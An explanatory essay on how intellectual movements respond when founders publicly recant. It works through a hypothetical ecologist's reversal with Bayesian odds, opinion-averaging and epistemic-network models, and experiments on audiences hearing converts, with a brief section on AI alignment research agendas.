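# How intellectual movements respond when their founders publicly change their minds

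## What counts as a founder's reversal, and how followers can respond

An intellectual movement is a group of people who work together to change what a field believes or how it does its work. Many begin with one person, or a few, whose argument persuades others to join. Occasionally a founder announces years later that the argument was wrong, after other people have built careers, courses and organisations around it. These followers may also change their minds, quarrel among themselves, carry on as before, or stop mentioning the claim and take up other work.

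The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross set out a general theory of intellectual movements in 2005, which Muehlhauser (2014) summarised in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* before interviewing Frickel. In their theory, a movement has a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change, its practices are contentious within its field, its members act collectively, and it lasts for a finite time. It is also political, because its programme would shift positions, attention and money from some people to others. Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win when their champions organise support for them, and that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. If so, a founder who withdraws an idea removes only one of the things that hold a movement together, and leaves its jobs, grants and alliances in place. Frickel and Gross offered their four propositions as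 a starting point drawn from case studies, and all four concern how movements emerge and succeed rather than what happens when a founder recants.

### Founders, core claims and reversals

Suppose an ecologist named Helen Marsh argues in her first book that burned forest regains its former species sooner if foresters leave it alone than if they replant it. Her readers start a society, a training course and a dozen field stations that monitor unplanted sites, and several regional governments stop replanting on the society's advice. Twenty years later, a new survey of 400 burned sites finds faster recovery where foresters planted. Eight months after that, Marsh publishes an essay saying that her claim was wrong and that foresters should replant.

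Marsh is a founder, meaning a person whose work started a theory, movement or research agenda, or who was its leading advocate while it formed. She would still be a founder if she had taken the idea from somebody's forgotten thesis, because her advocacy drew people in. Her claim about replanting is a core claim, one that the movement's other work or plans depend on. Without it, the field stations have little to monitor and the advice to governments has no basis.

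The idea of a core resembles one in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought that scientists work in research programmes, which are sequences of theories with a shared "hard core" and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. Core and belt together imply some observation. If the observation fails to appear, some part of the combination must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Scientists in the programme then adjust the belt and keep the core. In Marsh's movement, the belt includes assumptions about how far seed travels, how soon fungi return to burned soil and how many deer are about. If a monitored site is still bare after ten years, her followers can keep the core by attributing the failure to deer.

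Lakatos says the core resists refutation because the people in the programme decide, by "methodological fiat", to treat it as irrefutable. A founder therefore does not decide alone which claims are core. Marsh may regard her chapter on soil fungi as the most important part of the book, but if she retracts it, others may not care much, because they all built on the claim about replanting.

A public reversal is an open statement by a founder that a core claim they once defended is wrong, or that people should give it up. Several other events resemble one. If Marsh announced that recovery takes forty years rather than thirty, that would be a refinement, because it changes the protective belt and leaves the core claim intact. If she helped foresters replant because governments will not wait forty years, while still believing that unplanted forest recovers sooner, she would be changing only her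 strategy. If her papers mentioned the claim less each year until, a decade later, she recommended planting as if she always had, that would be drift. Drift may involve as large a change of mind as the essay did, but followers get no statement to respond to and may not notice. Few private doubts become public, so reversals are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the times founders change their minds.

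Refinement and reversal are the hardest to tell apart, partly because founders have reasons to describe a reversal as a refinement. Suppose Marsh writes that she is only adding a condition: unplanted forest recovers sooner where living seed trees stand within a hundred metres. If nearly all burned sites meet the condition, little has changed. If only one in twenty does, the movement's advice to governments no longer holds, whatever Marsh calls the amendment. A reasonable test is to replace the old statement with the new one and see how much of the movement's work still serves a purpose.

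### Four responses and the evidence for them

In updating, most followers adopt the founder's new position. In splitting, they divide into lasting groups, some holding the old claim and some the new. Keeping the old claim means that most followers still hold what the founder gave up. In silent dropping, the claim falls out of use and nobody records that people gave it up, or why. The table shows what each response would look like among Marsh's followers.

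| Response | Surveys of belief | How authors cite the first book | Teaching and daily work | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Most followers now favour replanting | Together with the essay, as a mistake or as history | The course teaches planting; the stations compare planting methods | The society rewrites its aims |
| Splitting | Two camps, still there years later | As support in one camp, as an error in the other | Rival courses | Members leave and found a second society |
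| Keeping the old claim | Most still favour leaving sites alone | As support, often with no mention of the essay | Little changes | Marsh leaves, or stays without influence |
| Silent dropping | Few hold the claim, and few can say when they stopped | Less and less, with no explanation | The topic leaves the syllabus; the stations turn to other subjects | The society lapses or changes its name without comment |

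All of these sources can mislead. A survey of members reaches only current members. If everyone who agrees with the essay resigns, a poll of the society will show near-unanimous support for the old claim, even though half of Marsh's original followers have changed their minds. Members may also sincerely say that the claim is wrong but keep reasoning from it, for instance by leaving seedlings out of the budget. Psychologists call this continued influence, meaning that a claim still affects people's reasoning after someone has corrected it.

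Citation counts are of little use unless someone reads the sentences around the citations, because a paper that attacks the book adds as much to the count as one that relies on it. Textbooks lag years behind changes in opinion. What people work on is better evidence than what they say they believe, since work takes time and money, but a technician with ten years' skill in monitoring unplanted plots has reasons other than belief to continue. Resignations and new societies leave dates and documents, though people also resign for unrelated reasons, such as pay.

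Silent dropping is the hardest response to establish because the evidence for it is an absence. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) argued that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as the study of personality, normally end in something like this way. People are enthusiastic about a theory at first, then try to apply it, get disappointing data, make ad hoc excuses and eventually lose interest. Meehl's example was "level of aspiration", a theory about how much people demand of themselves, which filled the journals of the late 1930s and early 1940s. Meehl looked it up in recent general textbooks and found that the phrase was either missing from the index or covered in a couple of sentences. Anyone can repeat that check, though Meehl did it informally and did not list the books.

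A second example in the same article, "risky shift," fits Meehl's account less well. This was the proposition that groups take more risks than individuals do. Meehl quoted a 1973 review of 196 papers in which Cartwright concluded that the findings cast serious doubt on the proposition itself. Because Cartwright had published the reasons, researchers who then lost interest were not dropping the idea silently. Theories can also fade in the way Meehl described without a founder recanting, so a claim that disappears after a founder's reversal might have disappeared anyway.

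### Whether followers are right to follow

None of the four responses is correct in itself. Suppose the survey behind Marsh's essay measured recovery five years after each fire, when planted sites are ahead because foresters have recently put trees on them. Suppose also that by thirty years the unplanted sites have regained more of their former species, so Marsh's original view was right. A movement that adopted the essay's view would have exchanged a true belief for a false one, yet its members might look open-minded to an observer who counts only how many of them changed their minds. Judging their response requires knowing whether they examined the survey and whether the evidence available to them at the time supported the change.

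Keeping an apparently refuted claim can also be reasonable, and Lakatos thought scientists are often right to do so. Copernican astronomy implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones as the earth moves. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but the astronomers who kept his theory until then were right that the earth moves. Keeping such a claim is not always reasonable, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version of the theory predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or makes ones that fail, and its defenders explain the failures afterwards.

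Marsh's loyalists would therefore do well to predict, before anyone has the data, that unplanted plots will overtake planted ones by year twenty. If they make a new excuse each time a plot does worse than they expected, outsiders have good reason to lose patience. Even then the verdict is provisional, because Lakatos insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover.

### Five questions for any case

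Cases differ so much in subject and scale that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the founder claim? The answer should come from what the founder wrote at the time, since a later retelling tends to make the old claim cruder or milder than it was.
2. What replaced it? Marsh moved to a rival view. A founder who moves to plain uncertainty gives followers much less to adopt.
3. What reasons did the founder give? Followers can check a survey of 400 sites. They can do little with a remark that the idea no longer feels right.
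4. What did followers do? The answer should give a date, because a movement that looks united after one year may have split by the fifth.
5. How does the claim stand now? This is the question about truth, and it needs evidence that depends on neither the founder nor the followers.

### Famous cases and shared evidence

People remember striking cases, such as a founder who recants and sets off a bitter schism, and tend to forget corrections that everybody accepts within a month. Silent dropping hardly enters the record, since by definition nobody wrote it down. Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, found a similar problem in the philosophy of science, where historical episodes become stock examples haphazardly and often for reasons that have little to do with their value as evidence.

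One of their illustrations is a French prize committee that is usually said to have accepted the wave theory of light because the theory correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. The philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources and found that the committee's believers in particles kept their view for some time. The prize citation avoided the question of what light is, and the committee was more impressed by a less striking result about straight edges.

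Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how far this kind of selection can mislead. Political scientists had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all controlled or repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, the figure was 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. The test was simple, and Geddes did not present it as a refutation of the claim that repression helps growth.

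A historian of reversals can make the same mistake. Suppose that in every famous split the founder recanted in print, as Marsh did, and never told followers face to face. To find out whether print causes splits, the historian would also have to examine the movements that held together, because their founders may have used print too. Geddes recommends defining the whole set of relevant cases and sampling from it at random if it is too large to examine. Frickel told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the difficulty was finding a way to identify movements systematically across fields. Without a list of the relevant movements, case histories can show that a response happens and how it unfolds, but not how common it is.

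The other problem of inference is that followers may change their minds because of the same evidence that moved the founder. A year after Marsh's essay, most of the society favours replanting. Some members may have deferred to Marsh, which means believing something because a trusted person believes it, beyond what one's own study of the arguments supports. Others may have read the survey. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compared this problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing of optics could not learn just by watching whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or both respond to something else.

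People joined Marsh's society partly because they think as she does, so an argument that persuades her is likely to persuade them, even if they never hear that she has changed her mind. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that when unmeasured traits affect both who associates with whom and what people do, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. Even if Marsh changes her mind first, that does not show that she influenced the others. Her change in March is evidence of how she and the people around her think, and therefore of what they will conclude in June, whether or not she influences them.

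A comparison group helps show whether Marsh's essay changed her followers' views. If ecologists who read the survey but had no connection with her changed their views as much as her followers did, the essay probably added little. If her followers changed more, the essay presumably caused the difference, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. Experimenters can avoid the problem of unlike groups by choosing at random who hears of a reversal, but they usually use strangers and invented speakers instead of a real movement.

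### Alignment and research agendas

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, though researchers also use the word in other senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of social harm, and prevention of a takeover by highly capable systems. It traces the phrase "AI alignment" to researchers who, around 2016, were thinking about takeover.

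Work on the problem divides into research agendas, each a shared set of problems and methods based on assumptions about what will work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* briefly describes many of them. In the debate agenda, for example, AI systems argue against each other, on the assumption that in the limit it is easier to argue compellingly for true claims than for false ones. That assumption is a core claim in the same sense as Marsh's, because most of the work built on it would lose its purpose if it were false.

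*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the wider field of AI safety to philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to a single paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This is slightly too simple, since Jha and colleagues cite technical work on alignment from 2014, but few people were involved on either account. Individual founders may matter less now. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition are "less charisma-based" than those of the year before, although that partly reflects how the reviewers chose to compile the list. They also keep a "Graveyard" section for agendas known to be inactive, which leaves a public record when work stops, but an agenda can go inactive without anyone having found its core claim false.

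## How far a founder's change of mind should move a follower

A follower who hears that a founder has recanted must decide how far to change their own view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives an answer if the follower can say how strong each piece of evidence is. Ines, for example, manages a field station in Helen Marsh's society and believes the argument of Marsh's first book, that burned forest recovers sooner if foresters leave it alone. The numbers in her story were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates from any real movement.

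### One founder, one follower and ten colleagues

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 2:1 mean that a claim is twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. When Ines gets new evidence, she multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

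She begins undecided, with odds of 1:1. Her own small study produces a result that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a ratio of 2:1. She also knows that Marsh endorses the claim. She thinks an ecologist of Marsh's ability would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 4:1. Her odds are therefore 1 × 2 × 4, or 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

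Then Marsh publishes the essay rejecting the claim. By the same estimate, Marsh would reject it 20% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so the 4:1 ratio becomes 1:4. Ines should replace the old ratio with the new one instead of counting both, because Marsh knew the case for the claim when rejecting it. Her odds are now 1 × 2 × 1/4, or 1:2, and her belief falls to 33%. If she had only removed the endorsement, her odds would be 2:1 and her belief 67%.

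Suppose that, before the essay came out, ten colleagues also told Ines that they believed the claim, but they had only read Marsh's book and were repeating it. They would have said the same whether the claim was true or false, so their opinions should have counted for 1:1. Ines instead treats each opinion as independent evidence worth 1.5:1. Together they multiply her odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so her odds before the reversal are 8 × 57.7, or about 461:1.

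When Marsh recants, Ines changes Marsh's vote and leaves the other ten unchanged. The last column of the table shows what she should have done.

| | Before the reversal | After it, if Ines still counts her colleagues | After it, if she treats them as echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Ines's own study | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Marsh's opinion | 4:1 | 1:4 | 1:4 |
| Ten colleagues | 57.7:1 | 57.7:1 | 1:1 |
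| Final odds | 461:1 | 29:1 | 1:2 |
| Belief in the claim | 99.8% | 97% | 33% |

Ines has responded to the news as Bayes' rule requires, given what she thinks her colleagues know, but her belief has barely moved. Even two echoes would produce the error. Her odds after the reversal would then be 1/2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125, so she would still lean towards the old claim.

The same mistake can also make a follower move too far. If all ten colleagues read the essay and start repeating it instead, Ines will divide by 57.7 where she used to multiply, and her odds will fall to about 1:115, a probability of less than 1%. A movement that abandons a claim within a month may therefore have reasoned no better than one that never gives it up. But if each colleague had studied different plots, 29:1 would be the right answer, because their combined evidence would outweigh Marsh's change of mind. Ines can't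 tell which case she is in by counting the people who agree with her, so she has to find out how they came to agree.

People seem to find this difficult. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of research on how the pattern of contacts in a group affects its beliefs, describes a game with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then guesses aloud which colour is more common, so that everyone later in line can hear. Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together are either tied or favour red. The second speaker might have said "red" even after drawing two blues, for the same reason, and the third would have said it regardless. Everyone from the fourth person on then says "red" too,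 even if most of them drew mostly blue.

The third announcement adds almost no information, like the opinions of Ines's colleagues. In a laboratory version of the game, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that subjects did not realise they should ignore announcements from late in the line. Other experimenters found that some people trust their own draw when in theory they should follow the crowd, which helps everyone behind them.

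### Averaging opinions with books that never change

Few people keep a running total of odds. In a cruder model, largely due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly move to a weighted average of the opinions around them. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a large group that behaves this way ends up close to the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A movement in which every recruit gives the founder's opinion a fixed weight doesn't meet this condition, however many recruits it attracts.

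In the usual version of the model, everyone listens and changes their views, but a book's content stays fixed. As long as the training course assigns Marsh's first book, trainees will read its recommendation of unplanted forest, whatever Marsh now thinks. The book corresponds to the "stubborn agent" in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019), a source that influences others and never updates.

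Suppose every member of the society gives a share *a* of their attention to the old texts, a share *w* to Marsh, and the rest, 1 − *a* − *w*, to one another. The texts support the claim fully, so they count as 1. Marsh has rejected it, and counts as 0. If the members' present belief is *b*, then after one round of reading and talking it becomes

new belief = (*a* × 1) + (*w* × 0) + (1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*

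Belief stops changing when the new value equals the old one:

*b* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*

Subtracting (1 − *a* − *w*) × *b* from both sides leaves (*a* + *w*) × *b* = *a*, and therefore

*b* = *a* / (*a* + *w*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, again as illustrations, belief settles at 0.3/0.4, or 75%, wherever it starts. If all the members start out certain, belief falls from 100% to 90%, then 84%, then 80.4%, closing 40% of the remaining gap to 75% each round. If Marsh then gives a lecture that persuades every member completely, belief drops to zero, but the next three rounds bring it to 30%, 48% and 59%, and it climbs back toward 75%.

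The attention that members pay to each other cancels out of the formula. Their conversations affect how fast their belief settles, but the level it settles at depends only on the balance between the texts and Marsh. To bring belief down to 10%, Marsh would need nine times as much attention as the texts. Revising the reading list may be easier. If the course's teachers replaced half of the old texts, by weight, with new ones that reject the claim, the texts as a whole would count as 0.5 and belief would settle at (0.3 × 0.5)/0.4, or 37.5%.

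In a variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, the anchor is each person's own starting opinion rather than a book, and people permanently keep part of their weight on it. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general formula for where such a group ends up. If Ines and her colleagues all began as believers and each keeps a weight of 0.3 on that first opinion, the arithmetic is the same and they again settle at 75%, but new textbooks would not change the result.

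The weakest assumption here is that the weights stay fixed, which Golub and Jackson describe as rigid. A reversal might itself lead people to put the old book away or stop listening to its author. According to Zollman, two experiments on averaging confirmed that a group's estimate leans towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, but others produced results that averaging cannot explain. The 75% is therefore not a forecast, but the formula shows how people who keep listening to an author can go on believing a claim after the author has stopped believing it.

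### Communities that gather their own evidence

Ines and her colleagues can also look at more forest. Since the late 1990s, economists and philosophers have simulated communities that do this, often with a model by Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal that Zollman brought into the philosophy of science in 2007. Each simulated scientist chooses between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. They use whichever treatment they currently favour, share the results with their contacts, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

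Such a community can stay wrong permanently. If a run of bad luck wrongly persuades everyone that B is worse, nobody uses B again, so no new evidence corrects them. A movement runs the same risk if it follows a founder whose reversal is mistaken. If the whole society takes up planting, nobody will be monitoring unplanted sites when they overtake the planted ones in year thirty.

Zollman's simulations suggested a partial remedy. Communities whose members had fewer contacts reached the right answer more often, though more slowly, because a misleading result did not reach everyone at once. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner re-ran the simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) and found this benefit only in very hard problems. Zollman had set B's success rate at 50.1%. With six scientists running 1,000 trials each per round, having fewer contacts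 gave an advantage of only about two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and the advantage had effectively vanished at 53%. They concluded that cutting communication is poor advice for real communities, which rarely know how hard their problem is. The simulations therefore don't show that a movement generally benefits if some members never hear that the founder has recanted. Zollman's related finding, that a community does better if several views survive for a while, held up across different models.

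### Conformity and mistrust

People also like to do what their colleagues do. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave the simulated scientists an extra reward for choosing the same treatment as their contacts. In groups of ten, with B working 55% of the time, everyone ended up using the better treatment in 96% of runs when the reward was tiny, but in only 55% when it was much larger. The second figure is close to the 50% one would expect from people who care only about matching each other, since they have no reason to prefer either treatment.

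When the reward was larger still, everyone used the same treatment in 99% of runs but agreed about which was better in only about 16%. A founder's reversal could similarly change what followers believe without changing what they do. Marsh's essay might persuade most of the field technicians, but each would keep monitoring unplanted plots because the others did. A visitor who judged the society by its work would conclude that it still believed the old claim.

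Conformity can also split a community. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated two close-knit groups joined by a single link. When the pressure to conform was strong enough, the groups settled on different treatments in 25% to 50% of runs. A scientist at the link could learn that B was better and still not switch, so the rest of that group never saw B used.

Copying others isn't always harmful. In an earlier model, Zollman found that it often helps when each person has a single private clue and can state only a conclusion, because following the majority lets them pool their clues. The scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model can share their data directly, so they have little to gain from copying.

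A more serious gap in this model, which Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge, is that nobody in their simulations can influence others without feeling much pressure to conform. Many founders can. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Princess Caroline, who was in the same position. English physicians resisted variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox, until she had two daughters treated in 1722. It then spread quickly among the nobility. The simulations are therefore a better guide to how followers keep each other from changing position than to what happens when a founder changes position.

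A follower may also conclude that a founder who now disagrees with them has become unreliable. O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) adds this reaction to the same two-treatment model. The scientists in the model all see each other's data but doubt data from people whose beliefs are far from their own.

Suppose a scientist thinks a particular result has a 75% chance of occurring, and a colleague then reports that it did. If their beliefs are identical, the scientist becomes certain that it occurred. If their beliefs are 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, then at one of the settings O'Connor and Weatherall used, the scientist becomes 90% sure. If they are 0.5 or more apart, the scientist stays 75% sure, so the report has no effect.

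Without mistrust, every run ends in consensus, usually on the better treatment. With mistrust, half of all runs ended in lasting disagreement, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the model's settings. The researchers also count a run as polarised if even one person permanently dissents. A firmer finding is that more mistrust led to more polarisation and more false belief. Even when mistrust was too mild to cause a permanent split, agreement took two or three times as long.

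Nobody in these simulations publicly recants, but the rule implies that a founder who did could lose the power to correct the movement. Before the essay, Ines and Marsh held similar views and she trusted Marsh's data. Suppose Marsh's belief in the claim has since fallen to 20% while Ines's is still 89%. They are now 0.69 apart, so under the rule she would disregard the survey of 400 sites because Marsh is presenting it.

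Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who first identified Lyme disease in the 1970s, began to argue in the early 1990s that doctors were diagnosing it too readily and giving antibiotics to people who did not need them. Most physicians agreed, but others went on treating "chronic Lyme" with long courses of antibiotics. Each camp came to discount the other's studies, and angry patients sent Steere death threats. Steere never denied that the disease exists, so he had refined his view rather than reversed it. Even so, having discovered the disease gave him little authority with people who had come to depend on a broader idea of it.

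Everyone in the mistrust model reports honest data, so ignoring people can only do harm there. Real followers sometimes have good reason for suspicion. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added a propagandist who passes on to policy makers only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse treatment. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The editors of the society's newsletter could mislead Ines in the same way, without printing a false figure, by reporting only the sites where unplanted forest is ahead. The simulated policy makers were harder to mislead when they heard from more of the scientists directly.

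A founder has a better chance of changing followers' minds in the model that LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor present in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*. In this model, a false finding spreads from person to person. A retraction spreads the same way, but only to people who already hold the false belief, since nobody else has a reason to be interested. Any of them who hear it accept it at once. The false belief always dies out if people keep talking about the subject indefinitely, but if they lose interest, it can survive permanently among those the retraction never reached.

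In these simulations, retractions worked best when they came from the original source, because they could spread along the same paths as the false belief. A well-connected founding member who retracted a finding also did more good than a newcomer who refuted it. Delay sometimes helped, since a correction spreads faster once many people hold the false belief.

A founder is the best messenger if followers accept what they hear, but may be useless if followers judge people by how far those people agree with them. LaCroix and colleagues say their retraction model suits claims that people adopt without much reflection, such as a report that a certain drug reduces pain. It applies less well to claims that are controversial or depend on background theory, and most founders' core claims are of this kind. Mistrust probably matters more in a real movement than it does in the model.

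### Whether authors have authority over their own arguments

Both worked examples count Marsh's opinion as evidence without explaining why it should carry any weight. In one respect it carries none, because Marsh's book argues from published measurements, and a reader can follow the argument without knowing who wrote it. If the argument was sound when the book came out, Marsh's loss of faith does not make it unsound, just as a mathematician cannot make a correct proof fail by disowning it.

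Authors do know things that their readers don't, however. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) points out that the people who ran a study have privileged access to how they planned it, how they handled the data and which analyses they tried. It includes 13 statements by psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings. Two of them disclosed flaws that nobody could have found by reading their articles. Christopher Chabris had co-written a 1992 article on chess masters, which reported that the right side of the brain matters more than the left for recognising positions. He disclosed that he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding outlying trials and picked an uncommon one that gave the result they expected. Rickard Carlsson had claimed to have a new way of measuring stereotypes, but had not told readers about a further test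 whose results undermined the claim.

Rohrer and colleagues accepted only cases where the author's own mistakes were to blame, so the statements show that hidden flaws exist, but not that most reversals reveal one. Outsiders could also see some of the flaws. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine asked a journal to retract their 2015 article on women's preferences for makeup after a colleague who wanted to use their public data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the main analysis.

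How far a follower should move also depends on whether the founder has given up the claim or only the evidence for it. Chabris gave up only the evidence when he wrote that the claims about chess "may be true, but not because of our experiment." If Marsh says only that the evidence in the first book was bad, Ines should disregard the endorsement and go no lower than 67%. She should drop to 33% only if Marsh has come to think the claim is false.

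Founders also have a reason to go on defending what made them famous. The more biased a founder is in favour of a claim, the less their support should count and the more their recanting should. Suppose that Marsh would stand by the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Continued support is then weak evidence, with a ratio of 95:60, or about 1.6:1. Combined with the 2:1 from her own study, it takes Ines to about 3.2:1, or 76%. A reversal has a ratio of 5:40, or 1:8, and takes her from 2:1 to 1:4, or 20%.

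That holds only if founders rarely recant for reasons unrelated to the truth. Marsh might be tired of the argument, or have taken a job with a company that sells seedlings. If Marsh would recant 20% of the time even if the claim were true, the ratio is 20:40, or 1:2, and Ines ends at even odds. After publishing the essay, Marsh also has a new position to defend, so a second essay making the same point should hardly move Ines.

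All of this concerns a follower who cannot judge the new evidence directly. Suppose instead that Ines reads the survey, checks its methods and decides that its results are five times as probable if the claim is false, a ratio of 1:5. Her own study had put her odds at 2:1, so they are now 2:5, a probability of 29%. If the survey is what changed Marsh's mind, and she has judged it correctly, she should not also multiply by 1:4 for Marsh's recantation. Marsh's reaction to the survey gives her no further evidence about forests, and including it would count the survey twice, taking her to 1:10, or 9%. For the same reason, she should no longer count Marsh's earlier endorsement, provided she has also assessed all the evidence behind it.

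She may even end up disagreeing with Marsh. If she notices that the survey measured recovery only five years after each fire, when newly planted sites are bound to look better, she might give it a ratio of 4:5. Her odds would then be 2 × 4/5 = 8/5, or 62%, so she would still favor the old claim. She would have good grounds for this, and she could show them to Marsh.

Few followers are in such a strong position. A long argument contains many judgements that a reader can't check in an afternoon, and Marsh has spent twenty years on the subject. If Marsh read the same survey and drew a different conclusion, Ines may have misread it. She should therefore still give the announcement some weight, and more weight the less she can check.

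A follower who took the claim on trust has the least basis for resisting Marsh's change of mind. If they treated Marsh's word as 4:1 evidence when they welcomed it, they need a reason to ignore it now. Marsh's judgement may have declined, but they need evidence of that besides the reversal itself, because otherwise followers could dismiss any founder's change of mind in the same way.

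## Experiments on audiences who hear a speaker recant

Ines can use Bayes' rule to work out how much she should revise her belief when Marsh recants. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have been testing how much people actually revise theirs. They usually recruit people with no stake in the matter, show them a speaker who has changed position, and ask what they now think of the claim or the speaker.

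### An environmentalist who changed sides

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops. In 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he had been wrong. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, cut a video of the talk into three clips and showed each of 727 US adults one at random.

In the first clip, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas only argued for GM crops. He said that they need less insecticide, that they earn farmers in poor countries billions of dollars, that farmers want them enough to pirate them, and that the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second, which was about as long, he listed his old beliefs on the same four points, called them myths and gave his new ones. In the third, which ran for over three minutes, he also explained how he had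 changed his mind. He had realised that he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops, and had then read the research.

A convert might persuade people because listeners assume that anyone who risks losing friends and income by recanting must be honest. Earlier experiments suggested this. In 1975, Levine and Valle found that people who heard a message against alcohol thought better of the speaker if he was a reformed alcoholic than if he was a lifelong teetotaller. Alternatively, converts might persuade because hearing the old belief next to the new one makes the arguments themselves seem stronger.

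To separate these, Lyons and colleagues asked viewers to rate Lynas's credibility and the strength of his four arguments, both on seven-point scales. They estimated how much the recanting clips raised each rating compared with the first clip, and how much more favourable attitudes to GM food were with each extra point. Multiplying the two numbers gives the effect through that rating. The recanting clips raised the rating of the arguments by 0.28 points, and each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.53 on the attitude scale, so the effect through argument strength was 0.28 × 0.53, or about 0.15. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

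The table gives the effects through both routes, worked out from the published estimates for the 597 people in the main analysis.

| Effect on attitudes, compared with the first clip | Lynas recants | Lynas recants and explains why |
|---|---|---|
| Through the perceived strength of the arguments | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| Through Lynas's perceived credibility | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| By any other route | −0.063 | −0.024 |
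| Total | 0.084 | 0.129 |

Perceived credibility explained almost none of the recantation's effect on viewers, who found Lynas about equally credible whether or not he recanted. They responded more as Ines does when she reads the survey than when she counts Marsh's vote.

The result is less secure than it looks because Lyons and colleagues assigned the clips at random, but not people's opinions of the arguments, and asked about those opinions after asking about GM food. Some viewers may have called the arguments strong because they already liked GM crops. The two measures also overlap, since one question about argument strength was whether the argument had "helped me feel confident about GM crops". According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a summary from the institute behind the study, the recanting clips left viewers with more favourable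 attitudes, but the article tests only the separate routes, not the totals in the last row.

It is also unclear how much the recanting itself mattered. Messages that raise an objection and rebut it generally persuade better than one-sided ones, and only the recanting clips did this. A speaker who had never believed the myths might have done just as well by rebutting them, but no clip featured such a speaker. In addition, 54% of those who saw the first clip thought that Lynas had changed his mind, although he did not say so in it, compared with just over 90% of those who saw him recant.

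Few viewers had strong commitments on genetic modification to give up. Only 8% said they knew a lot about it, and 19% thought the issue very or extremely important. The message's effect through argument strength was no different among keen environmentalists, but this doesn't show that Lynas could persuade his own side. The researchers identified environmentalists by asking about matters such as recycling and pollution, which people can care about without having spent years campaigning alongside Lynas.

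### The cost to the speaker's reputation

Lynas didn't lose credibility by recanting, but politicians often do. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt ran 15 experiments for *Hypocritical flip-flop, or courageous evolution?* (2017). Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one with nearly 800 participants recruited online. Each read a statement by a member of Congress about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The statement gave either a moral argument, for example that the policy was a matter of justice, or a practical one about the cost of changing the system. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides, read the new reasons and then rated the politician again.

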